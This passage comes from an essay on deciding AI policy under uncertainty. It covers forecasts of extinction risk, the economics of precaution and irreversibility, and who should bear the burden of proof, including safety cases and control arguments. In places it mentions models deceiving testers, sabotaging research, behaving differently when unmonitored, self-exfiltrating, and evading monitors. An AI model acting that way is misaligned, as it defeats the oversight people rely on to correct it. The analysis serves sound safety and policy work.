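A randomised part of the survey avoids some of these problems. Field assigned each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was too small to show that the texts had any effect. Reading one passage for a few minutes is a weak test of what years of study might do. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect a good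 introduction to change more minds.

The safety researchers were much more likely than academics or industry staff to agree that existing machine learning methods could produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of the whole sample agreed. The safety researchers seem to have been better informed on this question, since the mathematical results of 2026 have made their answer look much more plausible. But those results do not show that they are right about the danger.

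### Which findings would change forecasters' minds

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would significantly change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the responses into 75 questions precise enough to have clear answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and the risk of extinction if that event did or did not happen.

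The theorem constrains such answers. The concerned experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average. If someone with that estimate thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise the estimate to 40% if it did, they must lower it to about 14.4% if it does not.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate, as a percentage of the most that any answer could. An event that would change someone's mind completely gets a low score if it is almost certain not to happen. These questions scored highest with the superforecasters:

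| Event | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's rights or assets through administrative decisions | 3.55% |
| Deep learning reaches a set level of revenue | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |

All five are events in the world rather than discoveries about how models work. The best-scoring of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites was whether a project to align superintelligent AI would succeed, and it scored only 0.28%. But the experts also gave a lot of weight to alignment. One of their most informative questions was whether anyone would have built an aligned AI with very general abilities by 2070.

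This may help explain why the two groups in the 2022 tournament found it so hard to persuade each other. An expert who thinks extinction depends mainly on alignment could become more worried after reading about emergent misalignment, while a superforecaster who is waiting for concrete harm could read the same papers and remain about as concerned as before. Both reactions can be coherent because the two disagree about what the result predicts.

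GPT-6.1 Astra falls between the two kinds of evidence. The question about power-seeking requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after behaviour such as hacking, manipulating people or acquiring significant resources. Cancelling a release because of deception in tests doesn't clearly meet that standard, though it comes closer than a finding about a single feature.

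The scores are rough because they come from eight forecasters, all fairly sceptical. They are also predictions of the forecasters' own future opinions, which may be no more reliable than their other predictions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the first questions are settled in 2030, whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they expected.

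## What ignorance justifies when losses are unequal and irreversible

People have to decide on precautions before research settles how dangerous AI is. How likely a catastrophe must be to justify a precaution depends partly on the precaution's drawbacks and how well it works.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would remove a fraction r of the risk. The precaution prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth taking when

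p > C / (rL).

If C is 1, L is 1,000 and r is 0.1, the threshold is 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% should both take the precaution. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk at 0.38%, should refuse it, but should accept a precaution with the same C that removes half of the risk, because the threshold is then 0.2%.

People who don't understand how AI systems work are also unsure how to make those systems safer, so they have to estimate r as well as p. A precaution might have a 75% chance of removing a fifth of the risk and a 25% chance of adding a fifth, perhaps by shifting development to less careful companies. On average it removes a tenth of the risk, so the threshold stays at 1%. If the precaution were as likely to add a fifth as to remove a fifth, the average reduction would be zero, and no estimate of p could justify the precaution.

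These averages can mislead if the danger and the precaution's effectiveness are linked. Suppose safety research works worst where AI is hardest to control. In one world p is 2% and r is 0.05, and in another, equally likely, p is 0.4% and r is 0.15. The precaution looks worthwhile if we use the averages, 1.2% and 0.1. But it prevents an expected loss of 1 in the more dangerous world and 0.6 in the other. The average is 0.8, which is less than the precaution costs.

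*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a government can promise when r is unknown. It uses an example from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the example, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. The government wants to keep the risk in any month below about 5% without delaying development by more than a year. Without any safety research, the final model would exceed that risk limit 57-fold, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. This takes about 17 of the 30 months available if a company devotes all its computing power to safety and research is as productive as the group's judgments imply. If research is less than 57% as productive as those judgments imply, no policy can meet both limits.

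One policy in the model is a year of pure safety research followed by development at the original pace. It works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the remaining risk is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These results follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

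### When the spread of uncertainty matters

If a loss of 1,000 has a probability known to be 10%, the expected loss is 100. The expected loss is also 100 if the probability is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. Someone who must make a single choice now, with no chance to learn more, should therefore choose the same way in both cases. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, likewise holds that uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution, although regulators should allow for people's aversion to large harms and for the value of further information.

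The spread does matter if losses grow faster than the hazard. Suppose emergency services can cope with a few serious AI incidents a month but struggle with many, and the loss is the square of the number of incidents. Ten incidents a month cause a loss of 100. If the number is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the average is still ten, but the expected loss is (0 + 400) / 2 = 200. This effect disappears for a single all-or-nothing catastrophe such as extinction, because the expected loss is then proportional to the probability.

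Many people also dislike unknown odds in themselves. They would rather bet on a bag that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on a bag with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to pick. Such a person might treat a risk of either 0% or 20% as if it were 15%. *Precautionary principle* (Gollier and Treich, 2020) includes this "ambiguity aversion" among three effects that may support precaution. Whether this aversion is reasonable is disputed, since a person who avoids unknown odds may turn down a certain gain, as in Elga's pair of bets. It also gives little guidance when every option has unknown odds, and stopping AI development has unknown odds too.

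### Learning before an irreversible step

A wide spread matters most when people can narrow it before they commit themselves. Suppose that building a system is worth 50 if it succeeds and costs 1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and that not building it is worth 0. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, building now is worth

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55.

Now suppose that research costing 5 would reveal which risk is the true one. Half the time the system turns out to be safe, and the developers build it. Otherwise they stop. Finding out first is worth

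0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20.

If everyone already knows that the risk is 10%, building is still worth −55, but they learn nothing by waiting, so the best choice is not to build. The research is therefore worth up to 25 only because the system might be safe and there is a way to find out.

The research has to be fairly reliable to be useful. Suppose it is a test that never flags a safe system but misses some dangerous ones. If the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, running it and building only after a pass is worth 12. If it catches only 60%, a pass still leaves a 5.7% risk of catastrophe, and with these payoffs building is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 4.8%. The developers should then refuse to build whatever the result, so the test is worthless to them.

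Sometimes people can get the knowledge they need only by taking the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider. One argument for the collider's safety relied on tiny black holes evaporating, which no experiment had confirmed and which the collider itself could test. Some properties of very powerful AI may likewise not appear in weaker systems. The value of waiting then depends on how much researchers can learn from those weaker systems.

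Irreversibility matters in the example because developers who could easily undo a catastrophe might as well build first and learn from the result. In the 1970s the economists Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry showed that someone who expects to learn more should take stronger measures against irreversible harm. Their result is one economic basis for the precautionary principle, which began to appear in international treaties in the 1980s. Under the version adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

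The prospect of learning can also favour less precaution now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who consume something that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on the total amount consumed. If scientists will soon know more, people can delay sacrifices and match them to the danger later, but delaying may expose them to a larger risk in the meantime. In this model, expected learning justifies cutting back early only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means their tendency to save more when their future income becomes riskier. With the standard formula for people's preferences, the condition requires a coefficient of risk aversion below 1, and most estimates are higher. However, the people in this model can make up for early overuse by consuming less later, which would be impossible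 after an extinction.

In climate economics, by contrast, waiting usually means postponing emissions cuts, which makes it the less cautious choice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be optimal when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour acting early. For AI, the equivalent of acting early is restraining development before the dangerous step, and the case for doing so is stronger if that step may come before researchers understand the systems.

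### Price's argument from the Challenger disaster

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Seals called O-rings had failed in the booster rockets after a freezing night. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier, and they argued for hours against the launch. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

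In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price uses this case to illustrate the principle that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. If *Nature* was wrong, eight billion people could die, rather than seven people. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside need a much stronger case than people who want others to take it seriously.

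The break-even rule supports this principle, since a larger L lowers the threshold. But the threshold also depends on C and r, so a probability that justifies one precaution may not justify another. If L is 1,000, an investigation with a C of 0.01 that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. Halting a whole programme, with a C of 50, to remove half of the risk is worthwhile only above 10%. The Challenger engineers asked for a comparatively minor precaution, launching in warmer weather. Price's argument makes a convincing case for studying AI risk and listening to warnings, but a case for stopping AI development needs a separate estimate of what would be lost by stopping and what it would achieve.

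Price also suggests a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He bases it on commercial aviation, where he estimates about one serious accident in 10 million flights. This limit leaves out the benefits of AI, even though people accept much higher risks from surgery they need. Testing could hardly show that an AI's risk is that low, so in practice the limit would amount to a ban.

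His advice to listen to experts is harder to follow when the experts have a stake in the answer. Johnson found that all five members of the group that assessed the Large Hadron Collider's safety in 2008 were physicists from the laboratory's own theory division. AI companies also employ many of the people who know their models best. But Boisjoly worked for the supplier and his warning was correct, so a stake in the outcome is a reason to check what insiders say rather than ignore it.

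### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A result from climate economics seems to show that ignorance can justify almost unlimited precaution. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers people who have to estimate from limited data how widely future outcomes may vary.

Not knowing how widely outcomes vary makes extreme outcomes more probable. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a result more than 5 below the average is about one in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1, but the chance of a result that bad rises to about one in 4,700. When people have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, the probability of very bad outcomes shrinks only as a power of their size, rather than exponentially or faster, which statisticians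 call a fat tail.

Weitzman combines this with a common assumption about people's preferences, which is that an extra unit of consumption becomes enormously valuable as total consumption C approaches zero. Its value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If x is how far the logarithm of consumption has fallen, this value is e^(ηx). The probability of such a fall shrinks roughly as x^(−m), where m is larger the more people know. The product,

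x^(−m) × e^(ηx),

grows without limit for any finite m, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption in the future is therefore infinite, and people should apparently be willing to give up nearly everything they have now to secure a little more of it. This is the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He sets a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends, so the answer depends on how much people value its survival. In one of his examples, with η equal to 2, consuming a fraction c of today's amount is worth 1,001 − 1/c, and the end of civilisation is worth 0. Life today is worth 1,000, so a 0.5% chance of losing it is a loss of 5. Cutting consumption to a sixth of today's level would also lose 5, since 1,001 − 6 = 995. People should therefore be willing to give up as much as 83% of their consumption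 to remove the danger.

He calls the result a "generalized precautionary principle" and says that, other things equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the stronger the reason not to ignore it. He mentions "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable with climate change, though in 2009 he did not feel that any was nearly as critical. He also wonders whether the principle would freeze all progress if people took it too literally, and says he does not know how much more caution it warrants.

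Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the assumption that people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid zero consumption. On that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus also examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the worst were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss at normal levels of risk aversion. But these records, like the list of past inventions, could not include a collapse of the whole world. His best point may be that extreme outcomes are irrelevant to policy if no policy can prevent them, in which case r is zero in the break-even rule.

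*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) shows that the infinity disappears if there is any upper limit on the value of extra consumption. It also shows that a thin tail can justify more precaution than a fat one. Pindyck compares two distributions of future warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 4.1% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.67% under the thin-tailed one. But if the value of extra consumption stops rising before warming reaches nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending, because it makes moderate warming more likely.

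Pindyck nevertheless thinks that people should act against a near-existential threat if they can reduce it and it is not too improbable. That conclusion does not depend on the shape of the tail. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% needs only the break-even rule. Weitzman's result matters more to someone who thinks the risk is tiny but cannot say how tiny.

### Whether tiny probabilities would prohibit everything

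In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However implausible the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile in expectation. Precautions raise the same problem. The threshold C / (rL) approaches zero as L grows, so anyone could justify any precaution by imagining a terrible enough disaster.

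The economist Noah Smith (2025) thinks fear of superintelligence leads in this direction. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, he compares the call for a ban to the maxim "Never do anything for the first time". He points out that people can also imagine a catastrophe from synthetic biology, or from video games so absorbing that players stop having children. Hunter-gatherers could have rejected farming on the same grounds.

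Price answers that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny, and the median answer of 5% in the survey of AI researchers supports him. Dangers also differ in how much people know about their worst outcomes. Weitzman worried less about genetically modified crops because countless combinations of genes have already occurred in nature, and those that spread well in the wild are mostly there already. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit Earth. People who apply these tests can reject most imaginary disasters without rejecting warnings about AI.

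Precautions also compete for the same money. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. A society can't spend 120% of its GDP, so it has to spend less on each and choose the precautions that reduce risk the most for their cost.

The argument can still depend on a tiny probability if r is tiny. Even if the risk from AI is 5%, one person's donation might remove less than a billionth of it, so Pascal's mugging remains a problem for anyone who tells individuals to give up everything for this cause. It is much less of a problem for a government whose decision could remove a tenth of the risk.

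### What delay costs

Delay is expensive if AI would bring large benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

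(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

This calculation counts only people who are already alive. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that even very long delays that reduce existential risk can be worthwhile if future generations count too. The disagreement is then over L, which is far larger if extinction also means losing everyone who would have lived later. Average life expectancy also doesn't capture how people might feel about the gamble, since at a 97% risk the average depends entirely on a 3% chance of an extremely long life. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found, to its author's surprise, that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

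In Bostrom's model, delaying a launch is sometimes better than launching immediately. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose that the risk from launching is 20% and a year of safety research would cut it to 16%. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 84%, and a person has a 97.5% chance of living to see it. Their chance of benefiting therefore rises from 80% to about 82%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5% and falls to 4%, waiting reduces their chance of benefiting from 95% to 93.6%, so it is better to launch now. The longest delays are best when safety progress is moderately fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice under the model is never to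 launch.

Delay can also increase the risk of catastrophe. A rival with weaker safeguards might catch up, or a pandemic might kill people whom better medicine would have saved. If delay adds a probability q of an equally large loss, the break-even rule becomes

p > (C/L + q) / r.

In the original example, setting q at half a percentage point raises the threshold from 1% to 6%.

Both sides can therefore appeal to precaution. Opponents of superintelligence say nobody has shown that building it is safe, and supporters can answer that nobody has shown that forgoing it is safe. A strong precautionary principle, which forbids any activity with an uncertain chance of serious harm, would rule out both choices. Stewart calls this principle conceptually unsound. Pindyck describes a similar conflict over climate policy, where greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time but money spent on cutting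 emissions cannot be recovered either. Delaying AI also causes irreversible losses, because people die in the meantime. Still, a government can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

How much a pause achieves depends on its timing. Bostrom tends to favour moving quickly to very capable AI and pausing briefly before full deployment, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start adds little danger because the first systems are fairly safe, and what researchers learn helps protect every later system. Gan accepts that research may be more productive later, when researchers have stronger systems to study, but waiting would leave the systems built before the pause with less protection. An early pause is therefore better if researchers can learn most of what they need from current models,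 and a late one is better if the important problems appear only in their successors.

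## Who should bear the burden of proof

A government may have to decide whether a company can release an AI system long before anyone knows how dangerous the system is. If the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The side with that burden must supply enough evidence to meet a stated standard, and it loses if it doesn't.

### The parts of a burden of proof

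A rule about the burden of proof has to settle who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, who judges it and what happens if it falls short. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant goes free if it fails. In nuclear power, the burden falls on the reactor's designers, who in the United States have to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024).

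People usually argue about who should bear the burden of proof, but who judges the evidence and who has access to it can matter just as much. Requiring a developer to prove its model safe does little if the developer can choose its own judge. A government may have the authority to block any model it proves dangerous, but it has little power in practice if only the developer holds the evidence.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) criticises responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if they find any. Miotti objects that these policies treat a model as safe until testers show otherwise, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show safety first. AI companies do the testing, but under the policies Miotti examined, they also set the standard, judged the results, and could break the policy if they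 thought a competitor was creating unacceptable risks. Development continued if a test found nothing, even if the test was weak.

### Settling a fact and granting permission

In an argument about what is true, people have to support their claims. Someone who says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone needs evidence, and so does someone who says that it almost certainly won't. If neither has enough, an onlooker can remain uncertain and put the probability at 10% or 30%. A company, however, has to either release a system or withhold it. The burden of proof determines which happens when the evidence is inconclusive, without settling what is true. Similarly, a jury can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, and a regulator can refuse a licence for a reactor that is probably safe.

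Tyler Cowen thinks people who worry about AI need to make a more convincing case, while Huw Price thinks those who dismiss the danger need to make the stronger case. They can both be right, because Cowen's demand is a reasonable reply to a confident forecast of extinction, while Price's concerns what to do while the risk is unknown, when people need more assurance if a failure would be worse.

How strong the proof should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Similarly, if wrongly allowing a dangerous system loses L and wrongly refusing a safe one loses B, a regulator should allow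 the system only if

P(safe) > L / (L + B).

With the payoffs in the earlier example of waiting for research, the standard is about 95.2%, so a regulator who thinks a system is 90% likely to be safe should refuse it.

The formula gives the same answer no matter who presents the evidence, provided the regulator sees all of it. But much of the evidence about an AI system doesn't exist until someone pays for an experiment, and who bears the burden of proof affects whether anyone pays for one.

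### Why builders might have to carry it

Suppose a release is worth 50 to a developer, and a test costing 5 has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw that would stop the release. If the government has to prove danger, running the test costs the developer 5 plus an expected 10 in lost revenue, so the developer is better off not looking. If the developer may release the system only after passing the test, testing is worth

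0.8 × 50 − 5 = 35,

and not testing is worth nothing. Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation also give it some reason to test, so the real difference is probably smaller than this.

Developers also hold most of the evidence that already exists. Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that under one proposed law the government might see inside a company only through an evaluator the company had picked. Developers' ignorance of how their models work slightly weakens this argument for placing the burden on them, because they can't withhold an explanation they don't have. But a developer still has the weights, the training data, the records of internal use and the computing power for experiments, so it can reduce its own ignorance much more easily than a regulator or a member of the public could.

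Another argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is fairness. The developer chose to create the danger and makes money from a release, while people who never agreed to the risk share the losses. However, patients who would have received better medicine also lose if a regulator refuses a safe system, and nobody represents them if the regulator looks only at the developer's evidence of safety.

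### Affirmative safety

Under what Wasil and colleagues call "affirmative safety," developers of high-risk AI would have to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for AI causing a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for automation causing an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

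A regulator would have to define such limits more fully before enforcing them. The illustrations don't specify a period, or whether a limit applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during one deployment. If fifty independent deployments each carried that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9%. If each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would be about 0.05%.

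To compare risk limits, we also need to know what each percentage is a share of. Miotti cites an American nuclear standard as requiring less than a 0.1% chance that a reactor increases cancer risks for people nearby. But Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote that the regulator's safety goals limit the risk of death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of certain other risks that people already face. If those other risks kill one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the limit is one in two million rather than one in a thousand.

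The regulator also has to allow for mistakes in the developer's reasoning. When the limit is as low as 1 in 100,000, even a small chance of a serious flaw could matter more than the risk the developer calculates.

Wasil and colleagues first consider evidence from a model's behavior. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train a system, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only how to give answers the novice would believe. Regulators could also ask for evidence about the model's internals. A developer might receive 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs and have to use interpretability tools to identify the models that would disobey instructions if they detected no monitoring. Training methods with mathematical guarantees of safety would also provide evidence, though few such guarantees exist for leading models. Developers would also have to show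 that they can protect the model's weights from theft, that their staff take safety seriously and that they can respond to an emergency.

Wasil and colleagues regard poor understanding as a source of risk in itself and suggest that regulators could require developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations. If regulators demanded this for all of a leading model's uses, no developer could comply today, so developers would need another way to make their case.

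### What builders could submit without understanding

One option is a safety case, a structured argument that six industries in Britain already use. In Clymer and colleagues' version for AI, the developer first describes the whole system it wants to deploy, including the people and software that will supervise the models. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the weights. Finally, it divides the system into parts and argues that they are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, alone or together.

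Clymer and colleagues illustrate the possible arguments with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is a baby, is in jail, or doesn't steal, or because a trustworthy head of security says it is.

A developer can argue that an AI system is safe by showing that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A team of testers lists ways the system might cause one and designs safer tasks that require similar abilities, such as answering questions about biological weapons instead of making them. The developer then trains the system on human demonstrations of those tasks, in case it is hiding an ability, and checks that it still fails them by a wide margin. None of this requires knowing how the system works, although researchers don't fully understand when such training reveals a hidden ability. Clymer and colleagues rate the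 argument as strong and practical, but not for powerful AI. They expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. That makes the argument much harder to use for leading models now than it was in 2024.

For a more capable system, the developer can argue that the restrictions on it are strong enough, as with the robber in jail. The developer assumes that the system will do its best to cause a catastrophe, and has testers look for ways around the monitoring and other safeguards. This argument also requires no account of the system's goals, but the testers must be about as good as the system at finding ways to escape. Clymer and colleagues doubt that people could match a superhuman AI at this.

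If the system could get past the restrictions, the developer has to show that it wouldn't try. One approach is to arrange several models so that a catastrophe requires all of them to misbehave at once. For example, two watchdog models might check everything an agent does. The developer can measure how often each model misbehaves by itself and release the system in stages to detect an increase before several failures coincide. But staged release gives no warning if the models start misbehaving together, so the developer also has to rule out shared causes, such as one instruction that disables every model, or models that all behave well only until they have an opportunity to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues think that making a cautious argument of this type for advanced AI probably requires fundamental research advances.

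People can rely on an AI adviser, as they would on a head of security, to assess systems too complex for them to judge, but somebody first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments based on monitoring, written reasoning and testbeds highest for practicality, strength and usefulness with powerful AI, though no argument got full marks. The written reasoning of some leading models has since become harder to monitor.

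Even without understanding a system's mechanisms, a developer today can make a serious case that the system is safe if it is weak, or if it is stronger but has limited access and close supervision. The developer could not make that case for a very powerful system that acts freely on its own.

Safety cases have a weakness even where engineers understand the machine well. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, criticised the aircraft's safety case and proposed replacing such documents with "risk cases", so that people would look for what might go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both for AI. Outside experts, publicly funded if necessary, would write the risk case, and the regulator would put the AI system "on trial". Auditors would keep monitoring the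 system after its release and could withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

### Standards that nobody can meet

Under Miotti's proposal, developers could train models above a certain amount of computing power only if they provided evidence that the models were safe. Only an international consortium could train models above 10^24 operations, described as around the size of ChatGPT. The required evidence might include proof that a model cannot autonomously deceive people, but Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If companies can't provide the evidence, the requirement would effectively ban their more powerful systems, including any that are safe.

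Supporters might accept the ban because it would end once researchers learned how to show safety, and companies would have a strong reason to fund that research. This is reasonable if the research has a good chance of succeeding. But researchers may never be able to show that the risk is as low as 1 in 100,000, since engineers have struggled to demonstrate very low failure rates even in programs they wrote line by line. A regulator should state what evidence would satisfy the standard. If it knows of none, it should openly defend the policy as a ban and count what people would lose.

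The same difficulty arises if the burden falls on the government. As Amodei pointed out in 2025, people who can't see a model's mechanisms struggle to find definitive evidence of danger. If the government needs such evidence to block a model, developers may in practice be free to release anything. Whoever does not have the burden benefits from this ignorance, so neither choice is neutral.

### The legitimacy objection

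In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to strict rules, arguing that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, especially if the policy is expensive and some people bear much more of the cost than others. For example, many people and companies benefit from AI models whose weights anyone can download, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could convince them to give these up because of a speculative future risk.

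In their view, advocates of restrictions must therefore justify high estimates of the risk, including by answering the charge that such estimates are biased upwards. They don't think critics have to give equal attention to reasons the estimates might be too low, though they say this would change if people started defending restrictions on the basis of low estimates.

This objection is convincing against a government that shuts down an industry because the median risk estimate in a survey was 5%. It is less convincing as a case against all rules that put the burden of proof on developers. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that a powerful AI system is safe. If a company acts on that belief and is wrong, people who never accepted the risk suffer the consequences. A government can defend a licensing rule without adopting anyone's probability of extinction. It can point out that the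 possible harm is severe, that experts disagree, and that the company can investigate more easily than anyone else.

A government can't demand proof of safety for every danger that someone imagines. A sensible approach is to have the people who want a rule first show that the danger is credible, with experiments, incidents or a well-supported argument, and then require the developer to respond. In experiments, models have learned to deceive users and sabotage research, and there have been real incidents since. This seems more than enough to justify demanding evidence from the developers of leading models, but it doesn't by itself justify banning those models.

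Critics have also applied the objection to much lighter rules. A leaked draft executive order, quoted in the post *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, describes California's SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure law based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. This is a weak argument against disclosure in particular, which limits developers' freedom much less than a ban does and helps people find out whether the suspicion is correct.

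### Whether strict rules protect large companies

A market leader may welcome a burden of proof that its rivals can't afford to meet. If a safety case costs $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends half of its revenue. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for a legal power to block dangerous releases, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted more accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance.

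A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be justified. Large companies also don't always gain from strict rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company put its business interests first when it drafted a law that would make it very hard to block a model. Legislators can reduce any advantage that strict rules give large companies by exempting small ones and paying for shared tests, but an exemption based on size is risky if a small company can build a dangerous system.

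### Graded standards

Many proposals try to avoid these problems by requiring more evidence as the danger increases. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would vary developers' duties by their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Miotti would vary them by computing power. Clymer and colleagues borrow a table from aviation in which the acceptable probability of an accident falls as its severity rises.

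At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the levels at which risks from their models would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting "good, not perfect" thresholds when evidence is poor, with a margin of safety for measurement errors. For example, if users usually get 30% more out of a model after release than testers did before it, a limit meant to apply at a score of 65 has to be set at 50 in testing. The paper also proposes comparing the risk from a model with what people could do without it, so that a developer need not answer for dangers that existed anyway.

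Graded standards of proof, which require more evidence for actions with higher stakes, are a good reply to part of the case against putting the burden on developers. A developer that can't justify a worldwide release may be able to justify a trial with a thousand supervised users, and learn from it. A government can also justify a reporting duty with less evidence than it needs for a ban.

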